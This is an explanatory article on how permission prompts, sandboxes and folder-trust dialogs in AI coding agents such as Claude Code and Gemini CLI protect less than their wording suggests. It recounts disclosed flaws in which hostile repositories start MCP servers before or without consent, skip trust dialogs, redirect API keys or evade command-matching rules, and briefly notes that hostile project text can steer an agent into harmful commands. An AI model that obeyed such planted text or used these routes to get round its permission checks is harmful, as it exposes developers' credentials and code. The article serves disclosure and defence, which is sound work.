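# Permission prompts and safety switches in AI coding tools that promise more protection than they give

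## What prompts and safety switches do in AI coding tools

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a program in which a language model reads and edits files and runs commands for a developer. It acts with the developer's own access to a machine, so a wrong command can delete work, send source code or passwords to a stranger, or install harmful software. The makers therefore build in controls. A permission prompt is a question the tool shows the user before doing something, such as running a command. A safety switch is a setting the user chooses in advance, such as whether code may reach the internet.

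Most agent products have controls of this kind. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 products, including coding tools, as they stood in April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let users write rules about what the agent may do.

Developers can rarely see the code behind a permission prompt or safety switch, so they have to rely on its wording. In several documented cases, the software enforced less than the wording described.

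### One session, from folder to network request

Suppose a developer downloads an unfamiliar project and starts Claude Code in its folder to fix a failing test. According to Anthropic, an interactive session begins with a folder-trust prompt, which asks whether the user trusts the folder's contents. Some of the project's settings take effect only after the user says yes.

The permission mode determines which actions the tool may take without approval. In Manual mode, Claude Code starts with read-only permissions, so it can look through the project by listing folders and displaying files without approval. Once it has found the fault, it must request permission before changing a file. The developer can approve the edit once or allow edits for the rest of the session.

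Anthropic's documentation shows the prompt that appears when the agent next tries to run the tests. It is titled "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands) and contains a short description, "Run the test suite", the command, `npm test`, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The developer can choose "Yes", "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", "Yes, and switch to auto mode", or "No".

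The repair may also need a file from the internet. If the agent uses a download command such as `curl`, Manual mode shows the same kind of prompt as it does for the tests. If the developer has turned on the sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a program can reach, another prompt appears the first time a command needs a new address.

By late 2026 many developers no longer saw most of these questions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several paid plans were to start in auto mode from 14 August. In that mode a second language model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it judges unsafe. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. In the example, the edit inside the project folder would go through without review, and the test command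 would go to the classifier unless a rule already covered it. The user still gets a prompt in some cases, such as when their own rules require one, or after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

This change has made one finding by Wang and colleagues outdated. They reported that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Auto mode comes close to doing so, although most of the user's own rules still apply before the classifier returns a result.

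### Sandboxes, allow-lists, helpers and unattended runs

A sandbox restricts a command while it runs. If a test script tries to write to the developer's home folder, the operating system blocks it, regardless of the command's purpose or the user's approval. Anthropic argues that a sandbox must restrict both files and the network, because an agent with free network access could send out secret keys, and one with free file access could break out of the sandbox and gain network access.

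Claude Code's sandbox protects less than a newcomer might expect from the name. The user has to turn it on. According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandboxed command can by default write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, but it can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain passwords. The sandbox applies only to shell commands, not to the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing or the platform doesn't support it, Claude Code runs the commands without it unless the user has set it to stop instead.

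An allow-list names the addresses, commands or programs that are permitted, and the tool refuses everything else. A Python project's allow-list might need only pypi.org, where Python packages are published. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, as it stood in May 2026, describes an allow-list of addresses for Codex tasks that run on OpenAI's servers. Internet access for the agent is off by default. A user who turns it on can start with an empty list, a preset of about 70 domains that developers commonly download from, or unrestricted access. The switch doesn't affect setup scripts, which run before the agent's part of the task and have full internet access. An allow-list also doesn't control what passes through a permitted address. Anthropic warns that any arrangement that lets traffic out can leak data the agent can read.

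An MCP server is a helper program that gives a coding agent extra tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The Puppeteer server, for example, lets the agent open web pages in a browser. MCP servers that run on the developer's machine have the developer's full access and run outside Claude Code's sandbox, so sandboxing the agent's commands does not restrict them. A project can include a list of MCP servers, and Claude Code has a separate approval prompt for these, which some kinds of session skip.

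Project settings are configuration files stored inside a code repository. Anthropic describes how a team can use them to pre-approve its test command, so that everyone who copies the repository gets the same permissions. This is risky when the repository comes from a stranger, because whoever wrote the code also wrote the settings. Claude Code therefore limits what these files can do. Some entries take effect only after the user agrees to trust the folder, and a few never do, such as one that would start a session in the mode that skips permission prompts. The user's own "don't ask again" answers go into a separate local file, which normally stays out of the shared repository. Approvals in that file take effect even if the user hasn't yet trusted the folder.

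In a headless run, nobody is at the screen to answer a prompt. A build server might, for example, start the agent each night to repair whatever broke during the day. From version 2.1.302, a headless run of Claude Code with no chosen mode starts in Manual mode and denies every action that would need approval, unless a rule or another program approves it. The agent on the build server could then run `npm test` if a rule allows it. If a settings file contains a typing error, an interactive session opens with a dialog, but a headless run skips the broken file or entry and, in most cases, carries on. A mistyped restriction can therefore drop out without anyone noticing.

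### Words, rules and enforcement

Each of these controls has three parts: the words on the screen, the rule the tool records when the user answers, and the enforcement layer, which is the part of the system that can stop an action. In the session above, with Claude Code in Manual mode, the three parts correspond as follows.

| Step | Words on the screen | Rule the tool records | Enforcement layer |
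|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the folder | A question about trust | A trust decision for the folder | Claude Code, which holds back some project settings |
| Editing a file | A question about the edit | At most, an approval that ends with the session | Claude Code's permission check |
| Running the tests | "don't ask again for: npm test *" | A lasting approval for commands that begin with `npm test` | The permission check and, if the sandbox is on, the operating system |
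| Reaching a new address from the sandbox | A question about the address | An approval for the session, or a lasting rule for that domain | A network proxy outside the sandbox |

The wording of a permission prompt can differ from the rule it applies. The prompt has a field where the user can add a comment for the model. Anthropic notes that before version 2.1.235, pressing Shift+Tab inside that field on a file prompt approved the action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment. A user who pressed it only to leave the field would have given that approval by accident.

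The gap between what a rule forbids and what the tool blocks is harder to see. Before a command runs, Claude Code's permission check compares its text with the text of a rule. A rule that forbids `git push`, the command that uploads code to a shared repository, blocks the command in its usual form but not the same upload written with an extra option in the middle. Anthropic says that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Approvals have the same weakness. `npm test` runs whatever script the project has defined under that name, so the script can change after the user has approved the command. The operating system, by contrast, restricts the running process, so its limits hold even if a command does more than its name suggests.

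An instruction to the model is weaker than either. If a user in auto mode types "don't push", the classifier will treat that as a reason to block a push. But the classifier relies on rereading the conversation at each check, so the instruction can be lost when the tool shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic tells users who need a hard guarantee to write a rule.

### Stated and delivered protection

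A control's stated protection is what a reasonable user would think its wording guarantees. Its delivered protection is what the software prevents when the user sets the control as its wording directs. A control overstates its protection if it delivers less than it states.

The same software can be described accurately or oversold, depending on its label. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools read or write outside the project folder. But unless the sandbox is on, a shell command the user has approved can write anywhere the user's account can. Anthropic accurately tells readers that the boundary "is a permission prompt" and explains what approved commands can do. A label that read "Claude cannot write outside this folder" would overstate the protection.

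Two other kinds of failure look similar but need different remedies. The first is approval fatigue, the habit of accepting prompts unread because there are so many. For example, the screen shows a command that will delete the project, and the developer presses Enter without reading it. The prompt was accurate and gave the protection it promised, so better wording may not help much. The second is an ordinary bug in a part of the tool that no control claimed to protect. If a flaw in the way a tool opens images let a malicious picture run code, that would be a serious vulnerability, but no prompt or switch would have misled anyone.

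A bug can make a control give less protection than it promises. Before version 2.1.268 of Claude Code, a rule that denied access to a folder through a symbolic link (a file-system shortcut) did not apply when the agent used the folder's real location. A user who had written that rule had done everything asked of them and was still exposed. Such a control fails the test whether the cause is a coding error, a design decision or careless wording, though the cause matters a good deal for the repair.

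The hard part of applying the definition is deciding what a reasonable user would believe, especially when the screen is brief and the manual is long. The saved approval for `npm test` is an example. Anthropic states in its permissions documentation that a rule saved from a prompt covers only what was named in the option the user chose. In its sandbox documentation, Anthropic explains that if a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside, and that a matching approval lets the retry run without a prompt. A developer who saved the approval in March and turned on the sandbox in June could easily believe that the tests were now confined to the sandbox.

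The developer has the better argument about the wording, because the option on the screen included nothing about leaving a sandbox, and few people have the manual open when they decide at the prompt. The vendor can reply that the manual describes the behaviour and that a stricter setting turns off the second attempt. The manual is still relevant to whether the vendor concealed anything, which is a separate question.

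### CWE-451, the standard category for a misleading interface

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of recurring kinds of flaw in software and hardware maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, already has an entry for part of this problem. *CWE-451*, "User Interface (UI) Misrepresentation of Critical Information", covers interfaces that do not properly represent critical information to the user, so that the information or its source can be obscured or faked.

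The entry dates from 2006, and most of its examples come from web browsers and chat programs, such as a padlock icon on an unencrypted page. MITRE distinguishes several forms. An "incorrect indicator" displays false information about the product's state. Truncation hides the part of a long file name that would reveal the danger. A timing fault shows the wrong indicator while the program is still switching states. In one example close to coding agents, an application stripped hidden formatting characters from a file name in a permission dialog, so the user saw one name and could grant access to a different file.

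CWE-451 is a subtype of a broader weakness, "Incorrect Provision of Specified Functionality", which fairly describes software that does not work as labelled. MITRE also lists a related entry for potentially unsafe actions that involve no user interaction, which fits a missing prompt better than a misleading one.

CWE-451 has drawbacks as a label for real cases. MITRE classes it as very abstract, asks analysts to look for a more precise entry before assigning it, and notes that the entry should be split up. MITRE also notes that many misrepresentations result from some other weakness, so the label may identify the symptom and miss the cause. MITRE knows of no effort to classify these problems by what is wrong with the interface. The definition clearly covers a permission dialog that displays the wrong file name. It is a poor fit for a manual that overstates what a correctly labelled switch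 does, because the false statement is not in the interface, even though the user who relied on it may be just as exposed.

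## The folder-trust prompt and its default answer

The folder-trust prompt is the first control Claude Code users see in an unfamiliar project. Anthropic has rewritten it at least twice since September 2025, when the company published a security advisory about the prompt's wording. In 2026 a security firm reported that the newest version again failed to explain what users allow by answering yes, but this time Anthropic declined the report.

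### The wording from 2025 to version 2.1

Until early September 2025, a developer who started Claude Code in a new folder saw the question "Do you trust the files in this folder?" and could answer "Yes, proceed". According to the advisory reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-37396* (2025), the warning "did not properly document" that this answer allowed Claude Code to execute files in the folder without further confirmation. Anthropic made the warning clearer, and most users received the change through an automatic update. The flaw has a severity score of 8.7 out of 10, which counts as high.

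GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) lists the advisory under a title that ends "Due to Insufficient Startup Warning", which places the fault in the on-screen text. Wiz's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6*, which lists versions before 1.0.87 as affected, classifies the flaw as code injection (CWE-94), so anyone searching the catalogue for misleading prompts would miss it. CWE-451, the entry for misleading interfaces, fits better, since the only change Anthropic announced was to the warning.

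*TrustFall*, published by Rony Utevsky in May 2026, includes screenshots of two other versions of the dialog. Utevsky works for Adversa AI, which sells AI security services and so has something to gain from an alarming result. His screenshots show that before version 2.1, the dialog warned that a project's list of MCP servers could run code. The user could trust everything, trust the folder with its MCP servers disabled, or refuse. Utevsky does not say when this text first appeared, so it may or may not be the clarified warning from September.

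Version 2.1 of Claude Code replaced the earlier folder-trust prompt with "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" The new prompt also stated that Claude Code would be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". The answer "Yes, I trust this folder" was already selected, so pressing Enter accepted it. The new prompt no longer included the warning about MCP servers or the option to leave them off.

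The new text still mentioned execution, which the September advisory had found missing, but it no longer told the user which part of a project could run code or offered a way to decline that part. That option was most useful to someone examining a stranger's project, who might want the agent to read the code but had no reason to start the project's own programs. Utevsky reports no reason for the change. Anthropic may have wanted a question short enough for people to read, which would be sensible, but a short question could still have mentioned MCP servers.

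### What "execute files here" leaves out

In Utevsky's tests, a project's MCP server, a type of helper program, started as soon as the user accepted the folder-trust prompt. The server has the developer's full access, so it can read login keys, cloud credentials, command history and the source code of other projects, and it can keep a connection open to a remote computer.

The phrase "execute files here" in Claude Code's folder-trust prompt understates what a user allows by accepting. The program that runs can reach the whole machine, not just the project folder. Its code can sit inside the configuration entry itself, so there may be no separate file to inspect. Because the phrase describes Claude Code as executing the files, a reader could reasonably expect the agent to decide later whether to run something, subject to its usual permission checks. But the repository's author chose the program,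 and it runs before the model has done anything.

Because the project's MCP server starts early, the later prompts also protect less. The server is already running by the time Claude Code asks about an edit, a test command or a download, and neither the developer's answers nor the sandbox can restrict it.

The trust dialog shows no command and gives no indication that a program is about to start. In Manual mode, by contrast, Claude Code shows the test command and waits for an answer before running it. An experienced developer might defend the dialog's wording on the grounds that "execute" already implies access to the whole machine, since any program, including a project's tests, has the rights of the user who starts it. That is correct about operating systems, but someone who downloads a project to read it has not yet decided to run any of it.

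Claude Code has a separate approval step for a project's MCP servers, so a user might also expect a second question. In version 2.1.129, which Utevsky tested, the project's own settings could approve those servers in advance. One setting approved every server on the project's list, and another approved servers by name. Claude Code accepted both settings from the repository once the user had trusted the folder. A hostile author had every reason to include them, so the second question was least likely to appear in the projects where it mattered most.

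The broader setting, `enableAllProjectMcpServers`, lets programs chosen by the repository's author start without a further prompt. Its name gives little warning of this because, as Utevsky points out, it reads like a switch for a feature.

He also found a slower route through the project settings that pre-approve particular tool calls. These approvals took effect after the trust prompt, with no separate warning. Unlike starting a server, this route depended on the model's behaviour, because nothing happened until the model called a pre-approved tool.

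### The same test on four tools

After Anthropic answered, Utevsky repeated the test on three other command-line coding agents: Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The trust dialogs differed, but in all four tools a downloaded project could approve its own MCP servers, which started as soon as the user accepted the prompt.

| Tool | Does the dialog mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? | Default answer |
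|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

A yes had the same effect in every tool, so the table compares little besides the dialogs' wording. Gemini CLI's dialog was the most informative because it named the servers that would start. However, the repository's author picks those names, and a harmful server can have the name of a routine tool such as a code formatter. The list could therefore alert a reader that something was about to run, but not show whether it was safe. Cursor CLI's dialog warned about MCP servers in general. In Claude Code and Copilot CLI, the user could learn about the servers only by opening the configuration files beforehand.

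The default answer was acceptance in all four tools. Better wording helps only people who read the dialog, so a user who pressed Enter without reading was as exposed in Gemini CLI as in Claude Code. Utevsky credits Cursor CLI with coming close to a separate MCP dialog that refuses by default, but his own table lists its default as trust, so it deserves credit only for its specific warning.

The comparison has limits. Utevsky gives a version number only for Claude Code. He considered the behavior a convention because four vendors shared it, and decided that he couldn't report a convention to a single vendor as he could a flaw in one product. His report therefore contains no reply from Google, Cursor or GitHub, any of which might have corrected a detail or explained a design choice. He writes that developers click through trust prompts dozens of times a week, but he offers no data for this.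 He tested software rather than people, so his results show what Enter did in each tool but not how many developers press it without understanding the question.

Adversa's commercial interest matters most for claims of that second kind. Its claims about the wording and the defaults are easier to trust, because anyone with the same versions of the tools can check them. Adversa also published a harmless demonstration that only opens the calculator on a developer's machine.

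### The red warning for bypass mode

Claude Code already had a more cautious dialog for a different danger, bypass-permissions mode, in which it skips its permission prompts. Anthropic advises people to use this mode only in isolated environments, such as a virtual machine, where the agent can't cause damage.

Utevsky found that when a project's settings requested bypass mode, Claude Code followed the trust prompt with a second dialog, in red text, explaining that the project had tried to turn off approvals. The preselected answer was "No, exit", so someone who pressed Enter twice without reading would trust the folder but refuse bypass mode. If the same project approved its own MCP servers, the first Enter started them, and no red dialog followed.

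Utevsky argues that Anthropic warns more strongly about bypass mode than about MCP servers, even though bypass mode is less dangerous. Bypass mode removes the permission prompts for the model's actions, so it leads to harm only if the model takes a harmful action. An MCP server runs whatever its author wrote, including code the model would refuse to run.

He slightly overstates the case when he calls the MCP settings "strictly more dangerous". In bypass mode, the model can run shell commands with the same user rights, and hostile text in a project might cause it to run a harmful one, so the possible damage is about the same. But an MCP server can do that damage without hostile text first influencing the model, which is reason enough to give the MCP settings at least as clear a warning.

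According to Utevsky, Anthropic replied that the two settings act on different parts of the system, and that the red dialog is an additional layer of defence in one place, so its absence elsewhere doesn't mean that a boundary is missing. This is a fair account of how a product acquires uneven protections, but a user could still reasonably take the lack of a red warning as a sign that the project had requested nothing unusual.

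According to Anthropic, a project's settings can no longer turn on bypass mode as of version 2.1.257. Before that version, the setting took effect from any file. This clears up an inconsistency in *TrustFall*, which lists the setting as blocked from version 2.1.53 but reports that the later version tested still accepted it behind the red warning.

### Whether a yes covers the whole project

Anthropic's security team declined Utevsky's report as outside its threat model, which defines the attackers and situations the product is meant to withstand. Under that model, the trust prompt is the security boundary for everything in a project's configuration. A user who accepts it consents to the whole configuration, including the list of MCP servers and the settings that approve them. Anthropic contrasted this with a flaw it had fixed in 2025, which crossed the boundary by letting servers start before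 the user had answered. It considers a server starting after the user accepts to be the intended behavior.

This account of the position comes from Adversa. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* describes it the same way, but Anthropic did not respond to the outlet's request for comment.

Adversa accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary where it likes, but complains that the dialog doesn't tell people what they are agreeing to. Utevsky argues that a reasonable user takes "trust this folder" to be about the code in the folder, and would not expect it to cover programs that can read everything else on the machine.

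There are good arguments for Anthropic's position. A tool that loads shared project settings needs some point at which they start to apply, and teams want a new colleague to get the same setup without answering a series of questions. The on-screen question about where the project came from is also sensible, since a developer who answered it strictly would refuse any repository from a stranger.

A developer may trust a project enough to have an agent summarise it, but not enough to run its programs. To answer the prompt, that developer needs to know which kind of trust it means, and the dialog in version 2.1 doesn't explain that. The older dialog did, and its middle option matched this situation exactly.

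Anthropic's own record also counts against its position. In September 2025 it treated a trust prompt that failed to explain the effect of "Yes, proceed" as a vulnerability, and did not argue that the user had consented by clicking yes. Anthropic could reply that the 2025 prompt did not mention execution, while the present one mentions it and omits only its extent. That difference is real, but if consent depends on an adequate explanation, failing to say that execution extends to the whole machine is hard to dismiss as a detail.

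Claude Code also doesn't treat a yes as consent to everything in a project's configuration. Besides the block on bypass mode, it withholds the credentials stored in the user's environment from commands that a project supplies for logging in to remote MCP servers because, in Anthropic's words, each is "a command you didn't write". The same reasoning applies to a local MCP server from a stranger's repository. The disagreement is better described as being about which exceptions to make, and Adversa has the stronger argument that they should include servers a project approves for itself.

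Utevsky proposes three changes to Claude Code. The first would make it accept server approvals and pre-approved tool calls only from the user's own settings, an administrator or the command line, and not from any file inside the project. The second would add a separate MCP dialog with refusal as the default, and the third would prompt the user once for each new server by name. The first change would help most, because it would stop a repository's files from approving its own servers and tool calls. The other two still rely on someone reading a prompt. With any of the three, teams that now share approvals through the repository would need each member to opt in, though only once if they did so in their own settings.

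### What the tools do now

By June 2026, a month after *TrustFall* appeared, Anthropic's documentation included a "Pending approval" status for a project's MCP servers that the user had not yet approved. Anthropic told users to start Claude Code to approve them. In its November 2026 documentation, Anthropic states more explicitly that in interactive sessions Claude Code asks for approval before it uses the servers a project lists, but that headless runs load them without asking.

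The newer documentation also contains the sentence "A cloned repository can't approve its own servers", but the surrounding text covers only folders the user has not trusted. Anthropic writes that Claude Code ignores approvals stored in the repository "until you trust the workspace", which suggests that it accepts them afterwards. If so, Adversa's main complaint still stands, because a repository that approves its own servers can get past the separate prompt after a single yes to trusting the folder. A test of the current version would settle this.

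Version 2.1.207 closed a related gap. Utevsky had warned that a hostile repository could include its own copy of the local settings file, where Claude Code keeps a user's personal choices for a project. Before that version, according to Anthropic, Claude Code accepted server approvals from such a file even in a folder the user had never trusted, as long as the file was not tracked by the repository. It now waits for the trust prompt in these cases, except in the user's own configuration folder. An entry that rejects a server takes effect from any settings file, whether or not the user has trusted the folder.

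Claude Code now checks for trust before more kinds of action, according to Anthropic's recent release notes. Users can give the agent access to extra folders, and those folders can point to catalogues of plugins, which are add-ons for Claude Code. Anthropic says that since 6 November 2026, the tool has registered such a catalogue only after the user accepts a trust prompt for that folder. A week earlier, one of its code-review commands began to check for trust before running Git, the program that tracks changes to the code.

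Changes like these protect people who have not yet answered the prompt or who refuse it. They also increase what accepting it permits, so the prompt's wording, which was vague in May 2026, becomes less adequate unless Anthropic expands it. On its security page, Anthropic says when the dialog appears but does not quote it.

Utevsky's results describe Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI as they were in spring 2026. Their makers may have changed the dialogs or the defaults since then.

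Organisations that use Claude Code don't have to rely on the dialog. An administrator can stop projects on every company machine from approving their own MCP servers, and nothing in a repository can override that setting. Few seem to do so. Alex Polyakov, Adversa's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that the company had not often seen such configurations, though this is the impression of a firm that sells security advice, not a survey result. A developer working alone can apply the same restriction, or read the project's configuration files before starting the tool. But Anthropic warns that the list of MCP servers doesn't show every server a session can load, because plugins and settings outside the repository can add others.

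## Trust prompts that come late, never appear or last too long

In September 2025, Claude Code's folder-trust prompt warned clearly enough that a project's MCP servers could run commands, but a hostile project could start a server before the user answered. In other cases, the tool never asked whether the user trusted the project, or kept relying on an old answer after the project had changed.

### Code that ran before the answer

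*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes a trust prompt that came too late. The two researchers, from the security company Check Point, had already reported the vague wording of the older dialog, and Anthropic had responded by adding a warning about MCP servers. They then looked for a way to run a program without the user's consent, and found one in the settings that let a project approve its own servers. Their test server only opened the calculator, which appeared on top of the trust dialog before the user had answered it.

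In a safe start, the tool asks whether the user trusts the folder and waits for an answer before applying the project's settings and starting the servers they approve. Claude Code applied the settings and started the servers while the question was still open. Refusing did not help, because the servers' code had already run.

The flaw is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-59536. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) reproduces Anthropic's advisory, which attributes the flaw to "a bug in the startup trust dialog implementation". It affected every version of Claude Code before 1.0.111 and has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Anthropic received the report on 3 September 2025. By 22 September it had changed Claude Code so that MCP servers wait for the user's answer, even if the project's settings approve them. An assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) listed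 no known exploitation as of 3 October, the day the advisory appeared.

Donenfeld and Vanunu also watched Claude Code's network traffic and saw the tool contact Anthropic's servers while the trust prompt was still unanswered. The requests appeared to contain file names and recent notes on code changes. They carried the user's API key, a secret that gives access to an Anthropic account and its billing. A project's settings could redirect these requests to another server, which would then receive the key.

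Anthropic fixed this second flaw, then published it as CVE-2026-21852 in January 2026. According to Donenfeld and Vanunu, Claude Code now sends no such requests until the user accepts the prompt. Utevsky instead says the fix blocks the redirecting setting in project files. A delay alone would still let the project redirect traffic after the user accepts.

Nizry, a researcher at the software company Sonar, logged what Claude Code did before the dialog appeared. In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, Nizry reports that it also ran `git status`, a routine command that lists changed files. A project's Git configuration can name a program for that command to start. Anthropic stopped Claude Code from running `git status` before the dialog, but Nizry found that version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands that early, and a project could use one of them in a similar way.

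He also found that Claude Code's project settings could run commands too soon, either through a helper script that supplies login keys or through hooks, which are commands the tool runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) records a further case involving Yarn, a program that installs JavaScript packages.

| What could happen before the user answered | Fixed in Claude Code version |
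|---|---|
| The project's Yarn plugins ran, if the machine had Yarn 3.0 or later | 1.0.39 |
| MCP servers approved by the project's own settings started | 1.0.111 |
| `git status` started a program chosen by the project | 2.0.34 |
| The user's API key went to a server chosen by the project | 2.0.65 |
| Another Git command started a program chosen by the project | 2.0.71 |
| A login helper or hook in the project's settings ran | 2.0.71 |

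Anthropic fixed all of these, one route at a time. Until the last fix, a user who read the dialog and refused trust could still have run a stranger's code. As a general remedy, Nizry recommends executing commands and loading dangerous settings only after the user has confirmed trust.

### Projects that made the dialog disappear

A different ordering mistake let a project suppress the trust dialog entirely. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026), an entry in an open database of software flaws, reproduces Anthropic's advisory for CVE-2026-33068. At startup, Claude Code used the project's settings to choose a permission mode before it decided whether to show the trust dialog. If those settings requested bypass-permissions mode, Claude Code skipped the dialog. A stranger's project could therefore put the user in that mode without the user being asked to trust the project.

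The flaw affected all versions before 2.1.53. Anthropic's advisory gives it a severity score of 7.7, but Cantina, which reported the flaw, scores it 8.8 in *Repository settings can skip the workspace trust prompt*.

*The Repo Shouldn't Get to Vote on Its Own Trust* (Crosley, 2026) says the fix reversed the order, so Claude Code checks whether the user trusts the folder before it reads the project's settings. The bypass setting could no longer suppress the trust dialog, but a project could still request bypass mode and trigger the red warning.

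A hostile project could skip Claude Code's trust dialog by pointing to a folder the user had already approved. Git lets developers keep several working copies of one repository, and a small file in each extra copy points back to the original. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026), Claude Code used such a file to decide whether a folder was already trusted, but did not check the file's contents. Once past the dialog, the project could run its own hooks immediately. The attacker first had to know or guess the location of a folder the victim had trusted.

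Crosley lists versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 as affected and 2.1.84 as fixed. Anthropic therefore introduced this flaw after repairing CVE-2026-33068, which supports his complaint that the company was fixing individual bugs without enforcing a general rule. His rule is that a tool should interpret nothing inside a folder until the user has trusted that folder. He proposes an automated test that plants marker files in a hostile sample project and fails if Claude Code reads any of them before the user answers the trust prompt.

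Applied strictly, the rule would stop Gemini CLI from listing a project's MCP servers in its trust dialog, because it must read the project's configuration to do so. A looser rule would let a tool read project files before the user answers, but only to display their contents, never to run anything or decide whether to ask. That would keep the more informative dialog, though a fault in the code that reads the files could still cause harm.

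Crosley presents Microsoft's VS Code editor as proof that the strict rule works. He writes that nobody has published a bypass of its core folder-trust feature since it arrived in version 1.57 in 2021. But Nizry cites one, in which the same `git status` problem bypassed the trust dialog in versions before 1.63.1. Microsoft's experience supports Crosley's proposed test more than the idea that a sound design is enough by itself.

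### Headless runs with no one to ask

A headless run has no screen to show a trust prompt on, so the tool's designers must either assume the user trusts the project or refuse to load its settings until someone has confirmed that trust.

According to Anthropic's August 2026 documentation, starting a headless Claude Code run with the `-p` option disables trust verification, so the run treats the folder as trusted. In June, Anthropic still listed an exception for runs that use a separate Git working copy, which required the user to have already trusted the folder. The note in the August documentation no longer mentions this exception. The exception shows that a headless run can check whether the user has already trusted a folder, even though it cannot ask.

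The risk is greatest on build servers that handle pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, sometimes from strangers. Utevsky found that Anthropic's official GitHub add-on for running Claude Code on such servers approves the project's MCP servers automatically, so a pull request that adds an MCP server can start a program as soon as the run begins. In a test with his own repository, he planted a fake secret on the build server, and within seconds the project's program sent it to an address he controlled.

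A newer Claude Code rule for headless runs denies actions that would need approval, but it does not cover this case because the MCP server starts before the model attempts any action. Utevsky advises teams to run the agent only on changes someone has already reviewed and to keep important credentials off the build server.

Google treated similar behaviour in Gemini CLI as a vulnerability. Its advisory of 24 April 2026, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. In earlier versions, a headless run automatically trusted the folder and loaded its configuration, which could let a stranger's project run code. The flaw later received the number CVE-2026-12537, according to Corgea's *Gemini CLI*.

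Since version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI has required explicit trust before a headless run loads the project's configuration. The same release fixed the mode that skips approvals, which had ignored the user's detailed allow-list and could run any shell command. Google warned that both changes might disrupt existing automated jobs, some of which could fail without a visible error.

The person who sets up a job can now declare the folder trusted in the job's settings, so the trust question is put to someone when they can answer it. But the declaration applies to every later run, including runs on pull requests nobody has seen yet. Google tells owners of jobs that process untrusted material to follow its hardening guidance before they turn the setting on.

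Google's default is safer. If a job's owner forgets about trust, Gemini CLI doesn't load the project's settings, and the job may break. Under Claude Code's default, the same oversight lets a stranger's configuration take effect, and the job may appear to work normally.

### Approvals that continue after the files change

A user can answer the trust prompt in time and still be exposed months later. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by a security research team, reports that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all attach trust to a folder and do not ask again when its configuration changes. A harmless example shows the order of events:

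- On 3 March, a developer trusts a project whose settings start one MCP server, a program that formats code.
- On 20 April, a colleague edits the settings so that the same server name starts a spelling checker.
- On 21 April, the developer downloads the latest changes and opens the coding agent. The spelling checker starts without a prompt.

The developer never approved the spelling checker. The tool checked for consent on 3 March and used the result on 21 April, when a different program was about to run. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, or check-then-use for short. In a real attack, someone who had taken over the colleague's account could add a replacement that steals passwords.

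Mindgard found nine other routes in Claude Code that depend on the same gap. In Codex, a project's configuration can also affect the sandbox and approval settings, so a later edit could weaken them. In Gemini CLI, changing the list of MCP servers does not bring the trust dialog back.

Mindgard reported its findings to all three vendors in February 2026. Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", OpenAI as "Informational / P5", and Google as "Won't Fix – Intended Behavior". None of them announced a fix in response, and Mindgard does not say which versions it tested, so there is no official list of affected releases. The vendors' reasons are known only from Mindgard's account.

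According to Mindgard, Anthropic replied that trusting a folder includes trusting what the repository contains in future, and that users should rely on code review to catch bad changes. This makes some sense, because a colleague who can edit the MCP settings can usually also edit the project's tests, which the developer will probably run without reading every line. A new trust prompt would not stop malicious changes to those tests.

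But a developer chooses when to run the tests, whereas an MCP server starts when the agent opens. Mindgard adds that a reviewer can easily miss one changed word in a forty-file pull request, especially if they don't know that the word determines which program starts. Code review also doesn't help when a headless run processes a pull request before anyone has reviewed it. Anthropic's defence therefore works best for teams that review configuration carefully and run the agent only on approved changes.

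Other vendors have treated the same gap as a flaw. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, used to tie approval to an MCP server's name, so the program behind the name could change without a new prompt. Cursor released a fix within 13 days of Check Point's report, and the flaw was assigned CVE-2025-54136, with a severity score of 7.2. VS Code also asks users to confirm trust again when an MCP server's configuration changes.

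### How often to ask again

OpenAI objected to repeated prompts because they could cause approval fatigue, especially if several tools each prompted for the same change. The risk depends on what counts as a change. If Claude Code prompted again after every edit to a repository, developers on a busy team might see a trust prompt after almost every download, and most would probably stop reading it.

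Mindgard proposes asking only when the configuration files that can start programs, or the scripts they call, have changed. The tool would store a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, when the user grants trust. If the hash no longer matched at the next start, the tool would show what changed and who changed it, and wait for a new answer. Mindgard expects this to produce no prompts in an ordinary week, because such configuration often stays the same for months.

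That is plausible for the list of MCP servers, but Mindgard gives no counts. Teams may edit the scripts more often than the list, and each edit would trigger another prompt. Leaving the scripts out would mean fewer prompts, but an attacker could then change a script the user had already approved without triggering a new one.

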